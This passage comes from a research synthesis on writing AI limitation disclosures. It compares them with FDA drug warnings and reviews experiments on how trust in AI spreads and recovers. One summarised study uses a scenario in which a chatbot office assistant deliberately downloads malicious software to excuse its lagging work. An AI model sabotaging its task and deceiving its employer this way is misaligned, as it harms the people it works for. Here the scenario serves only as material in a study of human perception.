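| Subject of the story | People in the experiment | Expected error after an algorithm failed | Expected error after a person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300, nationally representative | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud checks | 202, working or trained in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
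| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, no description of how systems differ | 403 across this row and the next | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, systems described as very different | | 4.64 | 4.45 |

In every row except the last, people expected significantly more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike. People rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human officials are, and the gap in expected errors nearly disappeared when they read that different contractors had trained the algorithms and that the systems had little in common. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference to the gap, but it was larger among people uncomfortable with new technology.

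The main weakness of these experiments is that everyone read about a failure. Without a group that didn't, the results can't show how much the story raised expectations of error. Some of the gap could exist because people expect more mistakes from algorithms anyway. The result in the last row counts against this, since a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after people read the description. However, that description told people almost outright not to generalise from one system to another.

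People also expected less error when a person was involved. Their average rating of expected error was 5.39 for a second algorithm working alone and 4.30 for one that would assist a human official. The lower rating may not mean that less doubt had spread, because people could have expected the official to catch mistakes.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* reports four more experiments in which people generalised more from an AI's errors than from comparable human errors. It offers a different explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be true.

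*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the comparison that the government experiments lacked. In its first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, or downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. People then rated how likely that assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to behave immorally.

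| Rating of immoral tendencies (1 to 7) | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot in the story | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The person in the story | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |

The sabotage therefore affected people's opinion of chatbots in general about 63% as much as their opinion of the chatbot that did it, compared with about 31% for human assistants. But the rises for chatbots in general and human assistants in general did not differ significantly (p = 0.07), so this experiment did not show that people generalise more about AI. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. Sabotage still damaged people's opinion of the whole group when the assistant was an AI, but not when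 it was human.

These ratings are a poor guide to how people would respond to a limitation disclosure, because they concern morality, and deliberate sabotage is much worse than poor performance on blurry photographs. Evidence on actual use would be more relevant. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and others in which people used several algorithms for prediction tasks. After one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use the others, even though the algorithms were unrelated.

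Generalising from one AI system to another is sometimes sensible, because many products run on the same few underlying models and may share their flaws, much as tramadol shared codeine's. But systems can also differ widely. In a trivia tournament described below, 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from about 30% to 80% accuracy on the same questions. Someone who judges them all by the worst will reject some good ones.

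### Moving to a better AI system

In most of these experiments, people could only use the AI or do without it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) let people choose between systems. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions, judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Each decision came with ten new systems, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

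Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time without AI. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high accuracy score, so a low score always meant a bad system. But a third of the bad systems also had high scores because they had done well in testing, even though they would fail in real use.

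| Bad systems out of ten | Decisions handed to an AI, with and without labels combined | Share of these that went to a bad system, no labels | Share that went to a bad system, with labels | Random choice among systems with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 48% | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 33% | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

*The second and last columns are calculated from the published counts and the design.*

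Accuracy labels helped people choose between systems but didn't clearly change how often they used AI. When three in ten systems were bad, people who saw labels got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten than people who didn't. The gain was about 0.8 when six in ten were bad. When nine in ten were bad, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

Erlei and colleagues describe the shares going to bad systems in the two worse markets as far too high, but the last column suggests that people used the labels better than this implies. When six systems were bad, two of them had the same high score as the four good ones, so even a careful person would have picked a bad system a third of the time.

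In the worst market, people's larger mistake was to keep using AI. Only one of the four high-scoring systems was good, so picking one at random would give a right answer about 34% of the time. People would have done better on their own, but the labels did not noticeably reduce how often they handed decisions to AI. A reassuring label can therefore move people from one bad system to another.

The bad systems in this market were unrealistically bad. A system that is right 15% of the time on a choice between two answers does worse than a coin toss. People would probably find it harder to tell real products apart, and would lose less by choosing the wrong one.

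### Falling back on one's own judgement

Another 30 people in the simulated market saw a second label showing the quality of each system's training data. For this group, nine of the ten systems were bad and one was right 90% of the time, but the two labels together identified the good one with certainty.

They handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, nearly all of them to the good system. They earned about 147 coins less than if they had always used it, a loss of nearly 20%. At 30 coins for each right answer, that is about five fewer right answers out of 30. It follows from these figures that they were right on roughly 59% of the decisions they kept, so they were relying on their own judgement when the good system was much more accurate.

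Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o supports the overconfidence explanation.

Doubt about the nine bad systems might also have spread to the good one. The researchers tested full information only in the market with nine bad systems, so we don't know whether people would have used a good system more if most of the others had been good too. The estimate of AI use is also imprecise because it comes from only 30 people.

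Relying on oneself makes more sense for people who know more than the AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Each team chose two AI agents as teammates for each game. On some questions, the first player or AI to respond answered alone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and shut out all its members. A team that lost confidence in an AI could mute it, which stopped it from answering these questions for the rest of the game.

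The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active. Together, these eight got 79% of the points that perfectly timed muting could have gained them. The human players were a good alternative because they got 20% of their answers on these questions wrong, while the AIs got 29% wrong. The ninth team, which had strong players, muted too readily and lost some good AI answers.

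An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it, so these players were responding to evidence. They also muted more in games on subjects where the AIs did worse, such as music and spatial reasoning. But about 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal, and another 18% came too early, by an average of about ten questions in a 20-question game.

Players could mute an AI to stop it from acting alone and still consult it on other questions. On those, the team agreed on an answer first and then saw suggestions from both AIs, including any it had muted. In the simulated market, by contrast, people had to either accept an AI's answer unseen or do without it.

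All the players were experts, and they learned about the AIs by watching them play, not from a disclosure. Ordinary users might be slower to notice an AI's weaknesses, and their own answers might be worse.

### Web search, rival systems and doing without

None of these experiments warned people about one real AI system and then recorded whether they switched to a web search or to a rival system with no warning. In the simulated market, either every system had a label or none did, so it cannot show whether people would take a missing warning as a sign of safety, as doctors seem to have done with some drugs.

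The experiment on medical questions provides some evidence that doubt about one AI answer can lead people to search the web. People reported more internet searches when an answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". The experiment does not show whether they would stop using the AI for later questions, or whether the pages they found were more reliable than the AI's answers.

People who distrust an AI may also give up the service it provides. Citizens usually can't choose whether an algorithm or an official handles their claim, but they can choose not to apply. In three of their experiments, Longoni and colleagues had people read about a failure by an algorithm or a person, then asked how likely they would be to apply for help if they needed it.

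| Service | Reluctance to apply after an algorithm failed (1 to 7) | Reluctance to apply after a person failed (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Financial help for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |

People were significantly more reluctant in all three cases when one algorithm had failed and another would handle their own claim. They were answering about a hypothetical need, and someone who had actually lost their income might apply anyway. If some people did not, their distrust could harm them much more than a few wrong answers would, because they would lose money or help they were entitled to.

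## What happens when a warning is withdrawn or the limitation is fixed?

Use of a drug can recover after regulators withdraw a warning, but recovery may take years and often starts before the withdrawal. Two years after the FDA removed varenicline's boxed warning, use among US veterans was still 58% of its peak. Prescribing of menopausal oestrogen had been rising steeply since 2023, before the FDA announced in late 2025 that it would remove most of the drug's boxed warning. An AI developer can fix a limitation within months, but users who learned about it may keep avoiding the system for the affected tasks. They may also miss new faults that the old disclosure doesn't mention.

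### The long fall in oestrogen use

In the 1990s, many American women took hormones after menopause to prevent heart disease and dementia as well as to relieve symptoms such as hot flashes, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) tested these hormones in two trials with more than 26,000 women aged 50 to 79. One trial combined oestrogen with the hormone progestin, and the other used oestrogen alone. Investigators stopped the first in 2002 because of extra breast cancers, and the second in 2004 because of extra strokes and no sign of protection against heart disease.

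FDA began changing the labels of all menopausal hormone therapy products in 2003, eventually adding a boxed warning about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) estimated from national surveys that the share of postmenopausal women in the US using hormone therapy fell from 26.9% in 1999 to 4.7% by March 2020. The boxed warning cannot explain the whole decline, because prescriptions fell sharply when the first results of the Women's Health Initiative trial came out in 2002, before any label had changed.

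Part of the fall in prescriptions was appropriate, because women who had been taking hormones to protect their hearts had learned that the pills didn't do so. Returning to 1990s levels of use would therefore be a poor goal. But prescriptions also fell among younger women with symptoms. The average trial participant was 63, while hot flashes are usually most troublesome between 45 and 55. FDA (2025) cites figures implying that about 14 million US women aged 45 to 64 have moderate to severe hot flashes or night sweats. About 2 million women of roughly that age received a prescription for oestrogen pills, patches or similar products in 2020. Some of the others had medical reasons to avoid hormones or didn't want them, so the gap is only a rough guide to under-use.

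The boxed warning also covered low-dose vaginal oestrogen, which acts mainly on nearby tissue and which the WHI trials had not tested. FDA rejected a petition to change the labels of these products. The Hospitalist quotes JoAnn Manson, a WHI investigator, as saying that FDA would probably want large randomised trials before changing the labels. It also reports that the warning was still making patients reluctant to use the products.

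### How FDA removed the oestrogen warning

On 10 November 2025, the FDA asked manufacturers of menopausal hormone therapy to remove statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning. It also asked them to remove the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time. Products that act on the whole body keep their cardiovascular and breast cancer warnings elsewhere on the label, and those that contain only oestrogen keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026.

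Critics objected to how FDA reached this decision, which relied on a literature review and a July 2025 expert panel instead of a formal advisory committee. Zeldes and Steinbrook (2026), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the advocacy group Public Citizen, wrote that the review did not appear to be public by late February 2026. They also quoted the nine living former members of the WHI trials' safety board, who wrote of the panel that "No panelist expressed an opposing view".

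These objections don't show that the decision was wrong, and the evidence differs for each part of it. The case is strongest for vaginal products, because the original warning applied results from trials of pills to a treatment those trials hadn't tested. For younger women taking pills, the evidence is mixed. Jacques Rossouw, in a commentary published by WHI (2025), notes that the trials included 8,833 women in their fifties, whose overall risk of cardiovascular disease did not rise. However, combined therapy increased breast cancer by a similar amount at every age. WHI took no position on the boxed warning, but noted that no similarly large trial since had changed the balance of risks and benefits for pills. It still recommends the lowest dose for the shortest time.

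### Has oestrogen use recovered?

Prescribing has risen since the announcement, but it was already rising. Bartelt, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Hormone Therapy Use Nearly Doubled Since 2017*, analysed the records of 163 million women who received outpatient care. The share using hormone therapy stayed at about 1.8% to 1.9% through 2022, then rose to 3.6% by April 2026. Among women aged 45 to 54, it rose from about 24 to 68 per 1,000 between 2017 and 2026. The overall share covers adult women of all ages, so it is not comparable with the 26.9% of postmenopausal women who used hormones in 1999.

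Truveta's *Estrogen-based hormone replacement therapy use is rising* (2026) reports a 19.1% increase in use between July 2025, when the expert panel met, and February 2026. Almost all of that growth came before pharmacies could have stocked a product with a revised label. In the Johns Hopkins hospital system, prescribing rose from 35 to 50 orders per 1,000 patients during 2025 and reached 61 in early 2026. Sarnak (2026), in *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause*, says the data ended too soon to assess the effect of the FDA's decision and suggests that media coverage of menopause had prompted patients to ask for treatment.

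None of these analyses compared prescribing after the announcement with a forecast from the earlier trend, so they can't show how much the removal added. England, where FDA labels don't apply, is a useful comparison. *HRT prescriptions five times higher than ten years ago* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the number of women prescribed hormone therapy there almost tripled between 2016/17 and 2025/26. Demand can evidently grow quickly without a change to a US label.

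Shortages of estrogen patches may be hiding part of the effect of withdrawing the warning. In CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action*, patients and doctors describe difficulty finding patches in pharmacies. Truveta saw no drop in patches dispensed up to February 2026, but use might have grown faster if supply had been better.

### Varenicline after the 2016 trial

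FDA withdrew varenicline's boxed warning on much stronger evidence. When it imposed the warning in 2009, it required the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion to run a trial of the suspected psychiatric effects. The trial enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries, about half of whom had a psychiatric diagnosis. Researchers randomly assigned the smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12. The results below come from FDA (2016).

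| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant psychiatric effects, no psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Significant psychiatric effects, psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |
| Did not smoke in weeks 9 to 24, no psychiatric diagnosis | 25% | 19% | 18% | 11% |
| Did not smoke in weeks 9 to 24, psychiatric diagnosis | 18% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

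In a trial, smokers without a psychiatric diagnosis were no more likely to have psychiatric effects on varenicline than on placebo. Among those with a diagnosis, the figures work out to about 24 more people with such effects per 1,000 treated with varenicline instead of patches, and about 50 more who quit. An advisory committee of outside experts discussed the trial in September 2016. FDA removed the boxed warning that December but kept a warning about psychiatric effects elsewhere on the label.

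By mid-2016, when the trial was published, the number of veterans using varenicline each quarter had already risen by about half from its 2014 low, to 9,251. It reached 13,199 a year later and 18,909 by the end of 2018. Desai and colleagues found that growth sped up significantly, but they could not separate the effect of FDA's decisions from the effect of the veterans' health system's own prescribing rules. Nicotine replacement had 96,103 users by late 2018, well above its level after the 2008 advisory, so doctors weren't simply moving patients from nicotine replacement back to varenicline.

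Quarterly Medicaid prescriptions had passed their 2008 peak of about 109,000 by mid-2016, before FDA removed the warning, and reached about 150,000 in 2018. Some of this growth probably came from new members, because many states opened Medicaid to more people from 2014. The upward trend did not change significantly after the trial.

Machado, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees*, measured prescriptions per 1,000 members to account for growing membership. The average rose by a third, from 1.14 a month in the year before the warning was removed to 1.52 in the year after. But the rate was already rising significantly before the removal, and its slope did not change significantly afterwards.

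Doctors already had several sources of reassurance before the boxed warning was removed, including earlier safety studies and the published trial. This may be why the removal had so little visible effect in two of the three datasets. It may still have influenced doctors who had not followed the research.

### A warning inherited from older drugs

In January 2026, FDA asked for the removal of a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the labels of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. These are GLP-1 receptor agonists, which copy a gut hormone that affects appetite and blood sugar. FDA had included the warning, which was not boxed, when it approved the drugs. It was based on reports about various older weight-loss medicines, not on evidence about these drugs. Labels for GLP-1 drugs approved to treat diabetes had no such warning.

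FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials of GLP-1 drugs, with 107,910 patients, and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also compared about 1.2 million diabetes patients who started a GLP-1 drug with about 1.1 million who started another type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in self-harm. FDA did not estimate how many people the warning had deterred. The number may be small, since the drugs became very popular while the warning was in place.

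An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by copying a disclosure from an old model to its successor without testing whether the weakness is still there.

### How long an outdated belief about an AI can last

If nobody tells users that a limitation is gone, they have to find out by watching the system work. Biswas and colleagues measured how fast people learn this way in their three-task experiment. They first asked each person how one right or one wrong answer would change their estimate of the AI's accuracy, which showed how firmly they held it. They then calculated how far Bayes' rule would move the estimate after each answer. People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would move them (52% in the main analysis and 47% to 49% in the others).

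Suppose an AI used to be right on 40% of one type of task, and a new version is right on 90%. A user who is right 75% of the time alone will rely on the AI only after their estimate of its accuracy reaches 75%. Suppose they hold the old figure as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, four of them right. Under Bayes' rule:

estimate after *n* new answers = (4 + number of new answers that are right) / (10 + *n*)

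The last column of the table is for a user who changes their estimate after each answer by half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

| New answers seen | Average estimate under Bayes' rule | Average estimate at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 24 | 75% | 63% |
| 50 | 82% | 69% |
| 104 | 86% | 75% |

Learning at half the rate takes more than four times as long here because each new answer counts for less as evidence builds up. Someone who sees five of these answers a week would start relying on the new version after about 5 weeks under Bayes' rule but about 21 weeks at half the rate, by which time the developer may have replaced the model again.

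This example extrapolates far beyond the experiment, in which people saw only ten answers per task. The true delay could be longer. Biswas and colleagues compared each person with an ideal learner who had updated fully from the start. If people's estimates only ever moved half as far in total as that learner's, the estimate in this example would level off at 65% and the user would never return.

Participants also had unusually good feedback, because they saw how the AI had done even on items they answered themselves. Outside the laboratory, a user who stops giving an AI a certain type of task no longer sees how well it does, so an outdated belief could last indefinitely. Similarly, doctors who stop prescribing a drug no longer see patients do well on it.

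Lost trust may be especially slow to return. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. If people react strongly to errors and weakly to successes, a system would need many good answers to make up for a few bad ones. Their own estimate, that people update their trust at half the Bayesian rate, averages over errors and successes.

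Telling people about the improvement could save them much of this learning. In experiments on government algorithms by Longoni and colleagues, one system's failure hardly affected people's opinion of another when they had read that the two had little in common. Users might likewise judge a new model version separately if they learn that it differs from the old one, but those participants were only rating imagined systems. In the multi-task experiment, the AI's accuracy on each task stayed fixed and nobody heard about an update, so it can't show how people respond to an improvement or to news of one. Users may also discount a company's claim that its own product has improved.

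### When a disclosure outlives the model it describes

An outdated disclosure can do more harm than no disclosure. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the AI was right on 95% of the 80 type A tasks and 40% of the 20 type B tasks, and the person was right on 75% of both types. Suppose a new version is right on 95% of the type B tasks but drops to 40% on 20 of the type A tasks.

| What users of the new version are told | Other type A tasks (60) | Newly weak tasks (20) | Type B tasks (20) | Total right |
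|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old disclosure, which they follow | 57 | 8 | 15 | 80 |
| Nothing, so they always rely on the AI | 57 | 8 | 19 | 84 |
| An updated disclosure, which they follow | 57 | 15 | 19 | 91 |

With the old disclosure, users do the type B tasks themselves although the AI is now better at them, and they rely on the AI for tasks where it has become worse. Withdrawing the disclosure solves only the first problem. It could make the second worse if users take the withdrawal to mean that the whole system is now reliable.

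The drug cases carry a similar risk, because FDA withdrew only part of its warnings. Smokers with a psychiatric diagnosis still need to watch for changes in mood on varenicline, and combined hormone pills still raise the risk of breast cancer. Someone who hears only that FDA has removed the warning could miss both. Zeldes and Steinbrook write that senior officials seemed to promote hormone therapy for preventing heart disease and cognitive decline when they announced the change. FDA has not approved it for either purpose, and WHI still advises against using the pills to prevent chronic disease. If women start taking hormones for these reasons, use will have recovered too far.

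Developers can often confirm that an old fault is gone before they know about any new ones. They already have a test for the old fault, but they may discover a new one only after many people have used the system, just as pioglitazone's link to bladder cancer emerged only after many people had taken the drug.

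## How should a limitation disclosure be written and tested?

A good limitation disclosure would appear beside the answers it affects, name the task the AI does badly and tell the user what to do about it. It would also say where the AI works well, compare its error rate with the alternative's, and give the model version. The support for these parts comes from drug warnings, short experiments and simple arithmetic, and nobody has tested them all together. A developer could test them together in a randomised trial, but it would probably need several hundred people because the most likely harm, that users rely on the AI slightly less for tasks it does well, is hard to detect.

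### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Most people who use a chatbot decide alone whether to act on its answers, whereas a prescription drug reaches patients through a doctor. According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), doctors and insurers provide a second check because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug they think unhelpful. AI has few such checks. Since even doctors often didn't know what a warning recommended, developers can't expect untrained users to remember a paragraph in a manual. AI Now Institute also points out that organisations often use AI on people, such as patients or employees, who are harmed by its errors and may not know it was used.

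The best response to an AI warning is often to check the answer before acting on it. Patients can't find out whether a drug will harm them without taking it, so their best response to a warning may be to choose another drug. Spillover also does less harm when it leads users to spend a few minutes checking a correct answer than when it leads adults to go without an antidepressant needlessly.

However, people may not check an AI's answers if checking takes much effort, just as many doctors stopped prescribing a drug instead of ordering the recommended tests. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, warns that long, fluent answers discourage checking. It describes an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which people agreed with 61% of an AI's wrong answers, but only 47% when they also saw relevant background facts. Developers may therefore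 reduce overreliance more by making answers easier to check than by only asking people to check them.

A drug has a limited set of uses, but people can ask a chatbot to do almost anything. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than the general models they are built on, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general model might cause harm. A company that sells a contract-reading tool can test it on contracts and describe where it fails, but the developer of the underlying model can't do this for every possible use. Doubt about one use of a general model could also spread to many others. AI answers can also be partly right, and unlike a patient taking a pill, a user can keep only the good parts, for example by keeping two paragraphs of a draft and rewriting the third.

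Models also change quickly, so a disclosure can become outdated within months. But a developer can sometimes fix a fault, which is better than warning about it.

Drug studies followed real prescribing for years, so they are better evidence on whether a response to a warning spreads and lasts. Most of them could not show which individual decisions were right, however, and the size of a fall in prescribing is a poor guide to how far use of an AI would fall. AI experiments are better for judging whether people reject wrong answers or correct ones, because they usually assign people to groups at random and use questions with known answers. But most are short. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed relied on lay users or crowd workers, and that researchers have seldom studied how reliance develops over time.

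### Proposals for drug-style labels

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for doctors. The idea came from a hospital model that predicted which patients would die during their stay. It was meant to help doctors discuss the goals of care with those patients earlier, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. That might have been dangerous. An earlier model had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, but only because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. Doctors who used its ratings to decide who got intensive care could have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

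The sample label covers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label includes directions for use, the model's performance in the local population, and a warning not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation.

*Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (Nsoesie and Ghassemi, 2024) proposes AI labels modelled on the FDA's prescription labels. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, Marzyeh Ghassemi says a label should make clear the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because medical practice changes, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and place matters because models tend to perform worse when moved to a new location. For a generative model that can do many tasks, Ghassemi wants the label to list approved and unapproved uses. If a developer discloses that a model for suggesting billing codes tends to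 overbill for certain conditions, users should not let the same model decide which patients see a specialist.

Ghassemi also expects labels to change what developers do. A developer who will have to disclose that a model learned only from male users' conversations has a reason to collect better data, even if users don't read the label.

The US government has tried a similar requirement. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to make available 31 facts about each predictive tool, including its known risks and how well it performs. The government decided in October 2026 to end this requirement from 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Officials said that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. According to the law firm Reed Smith,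 they also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when they proposed the change.

Most commenters opposed the proposal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software. A list of 31 facts is useful to a committee comparing two products but probably not to a doctor on a night shift. Placement may also explain why clinicians seldom read the information, since developers could put it behind a menu or a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). Low readership is therefore weak evidence against a short warning on the screen where the doctor makes the decision.

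AI Now Institute notes that US companies might challenge mandatory disclosures as a violation of free speech, and that courts may be more lenient toward requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information. A requirement to disclose a measured error rate would probably be easier to defend than one to state that a product is dangerous in general. If labels are voluntary, developers may leave out unfavourable results, as Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) acknowledge of their own proposal in *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*.

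In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 33 participants (78.6%) said labels would be necessary for AI tools in their care, though some worried that labels would confuse people or oversimplify. Their support doesn't show that labels work, and both Sendak and colleagues and Moon and colleagues say their own labels still need rigorous testing. Moon and colleagues also cite research in which information about regulatory approval and performance increased people's trust in an AI device and their intention to use it, which is good only if the device deserves the extra trust.

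### What a disclosure should contain

The disclosure should name the task on which the AI fails, in terms the user can recognise. For example, "contracts with an amendment" is more useful than "complex contracts", because a user can see whether there is an amendment. The evidence for being this specific is mixed. Doctors responded more to specific drug warnings, but regulators had not assigned the wording at random. In the main AI experiment, failure descriptions clearly helped with only one of six weak groups.

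Only indirect evidence supports naming the tasks on which the AI works well. Doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to adults after a warning about children, and people's doubts about one AI task carried over to the next. Describing how systems differ reduced this kind of spread in the experiments on government algorithms. Stating that a problem is limited to one task might also reduce it, but nobody has tested such a statement.

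The disclosure should also list the tasks nobody has tested, because users may take silence as reassurance. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) similarly found that people took a missing label for AI-generated images as a sign that a post was true. Doctors seem to have made the same mistake with tramadol.

An AI's error rate is most useful when the disclosure also gives the error rate of whatever the user would do instead. Comparing the two determines whether the AI is worth using, but there is only weak experimental evidence that showing users the comparison helps. People told that an AI was right on only 20% of certain hotel reviews were no more accurate on those reviews. The comparison may still help people who overrate their own judgement, as participants in the fact-checking experiment did.

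The choice of measure matters too. Technical reports often give the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has a condition above one who doesn't. Sendak and colleagues point out that the AUC doesn't help a doctor who has just received an alert decide what to do. The share of alerts that turn out to be correct would be more useful.

The drug studies most strongly support telling users what action to take, since UK prescribing fell much more when regulators restricted a drug than when they only described a risk. The two Scottish antipsychotic warnings fit this pattern, though the severity of the risks may explain part of the difference. The action should also be easy, or people will avoid it, as doctors avoided the extra tests.

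If users have to turn to something else, the developer should recommend an alternative and test it for the same fault. Most of the evidence for this comes from drugs such as tramadol and ondansetron, which shared the danger of the drugs they replaced. In the simulated AI market, reassuring labels also led some people to switch from one bad system to another. Moon and colleagues' label has a field for "fallback resources" to use when a crisis is beyond a mental health tool's scope. If a chatbot can't handle suicidal users, recommending an alternative matters far more than disclosing an error rate.

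The warning should appear where the user makes the decision. UK prescribing fell more after letters than after bulletins. In the AI experiment that found no sign of spillover, each failure description appeared beside the item it concerned. Both results are consistent with this advice, but neither study compared the same wording in two places with everything else held constant.

Finally, the disclosure should give the model version and the test date. No experiment has shown that this changes what users do, but it takes almost no effort and reminds the developer to repeat the test when the model changes. Sendak and colleagues also want a new label whenever a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, because performance can differ between populations.

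### Rewriting a general warning

Suppose a company's purchasing staff use an AI assistant to find terms in supplier contracts, such as notice periods and payment dates. The text under every answer reads, "This assistant can make mistakes. Check important information." In testing, the developer finds that the assistant often reports the old terms when an amendment has changed them. All the figures in this example are invented.

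| Type of contract | Share of all questions | Assistant right | Staff right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amendment | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Amendment | 5% | 60% | 85% |

The developer could replace the general warning with this:

> This contract has an amendment. Check this answer against the amendment before you use it. Search the amendment for the clause number, and if the terms are still unclear, ask the legal team. Don't ask the company chatbot, because it made the same mistake in our tests. On contracts with amendments, this assistant gave 40 wrong answers out of 100, while staff who read the documents themselves gave 15. On contracts without amendments, the assistant gave 3 wrong answers out of 100 and staff gave 10, so you can keep using it for those. We have not tested it on contracts in languages other than English. These results are for version 4.2, tested in November 2026.

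The first two paragraphs would appear beside the answer whenever the software finds an amendment in the file, with a button that opens the amendment. Staff could click to read the rest. The software will sometimes miss an amendment, perhaps because someone saved it in a different folder, and staff might then assume that the contract has none. They should also learn about this weakness when they start using the assistant.

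Staff who always relied on the assistant would get about 95.2 of every 100 answers right. Following the disclosure exactly would raise this to 96.4, a gain of 1.25. If they also stopped using the assistant for contracts without amendments, they would get 6.65 fewer right. The gain would therefore disappear if they avoided the assistant on those contracts about 19% of the time, or about 9% if they followed the warning only half the time.

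### Where the parts conflict

A complete disclosure may be too long for anyone to read; Moon and colleagues' label, for example, has about 40 fields. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), interviewees liked simple colour-coded labels for AI models but doubted that these could cover everything important. The usual compromise is to split the disclosure into layers. Moon and colleagues put essential information first, at a reading level suitable for 11- or 12-year-olds, and technical detail separately. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) suggests that clinicians and patients may need separate labels. Staff who use the contract assistant need the two short paragraphs beside the answer, while the people who decide whether to buy it need the full test results.

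Layering a disclosure means the developer has to decide what most people will never see. The first layer should tell users what to do, even if the error rates don't fit, because a user can follow an instruction to open the amendment without knowing the error rates.

Telling people what an AI does well may also make them over-rely on it. In the 2003 study of a soldier-spotting aid, explaining the aid's errors increased trust even when the aid did not deserve it. In the contract example, the assistant makes about 2.9 errors in the 95 answers about contracts without amendments. If staff used to catch half of these errors but stop checking after reading that the assistant is good at such contracts, they lose about 1.4 right answers, more than the 1.25 that the rest of the disclosure can gain.

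Leaving out the assistant's strengths is also risky, because staff might stop using it altogether. A sensible compromise is to report the number of errors instead of calling the assistant reliable, and to ask staff to check its work wherever a mistake would be serious. Only a test can show which risk is larger for a particular product.

Accurate warnings can also become too frequent. A buyer who sees the warning on 5% of answers may keep reading it, but one who handles mostly amended contracts will see it on most answers. Displaying the amended clause next to the answer would be better for that buyer.

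### A randomised trial

The developer could randomly assign purchasing staff to one of four groups.

| Group | What staff see | What comparing it with the previous group shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No disclosure | |
| 2 | General warning | Effect of being told that errors are possible |
| 3 | Failure description | Effect of being told where they are likely |
| 4 | Failure description, action and alternative | Effect of being told what to do |

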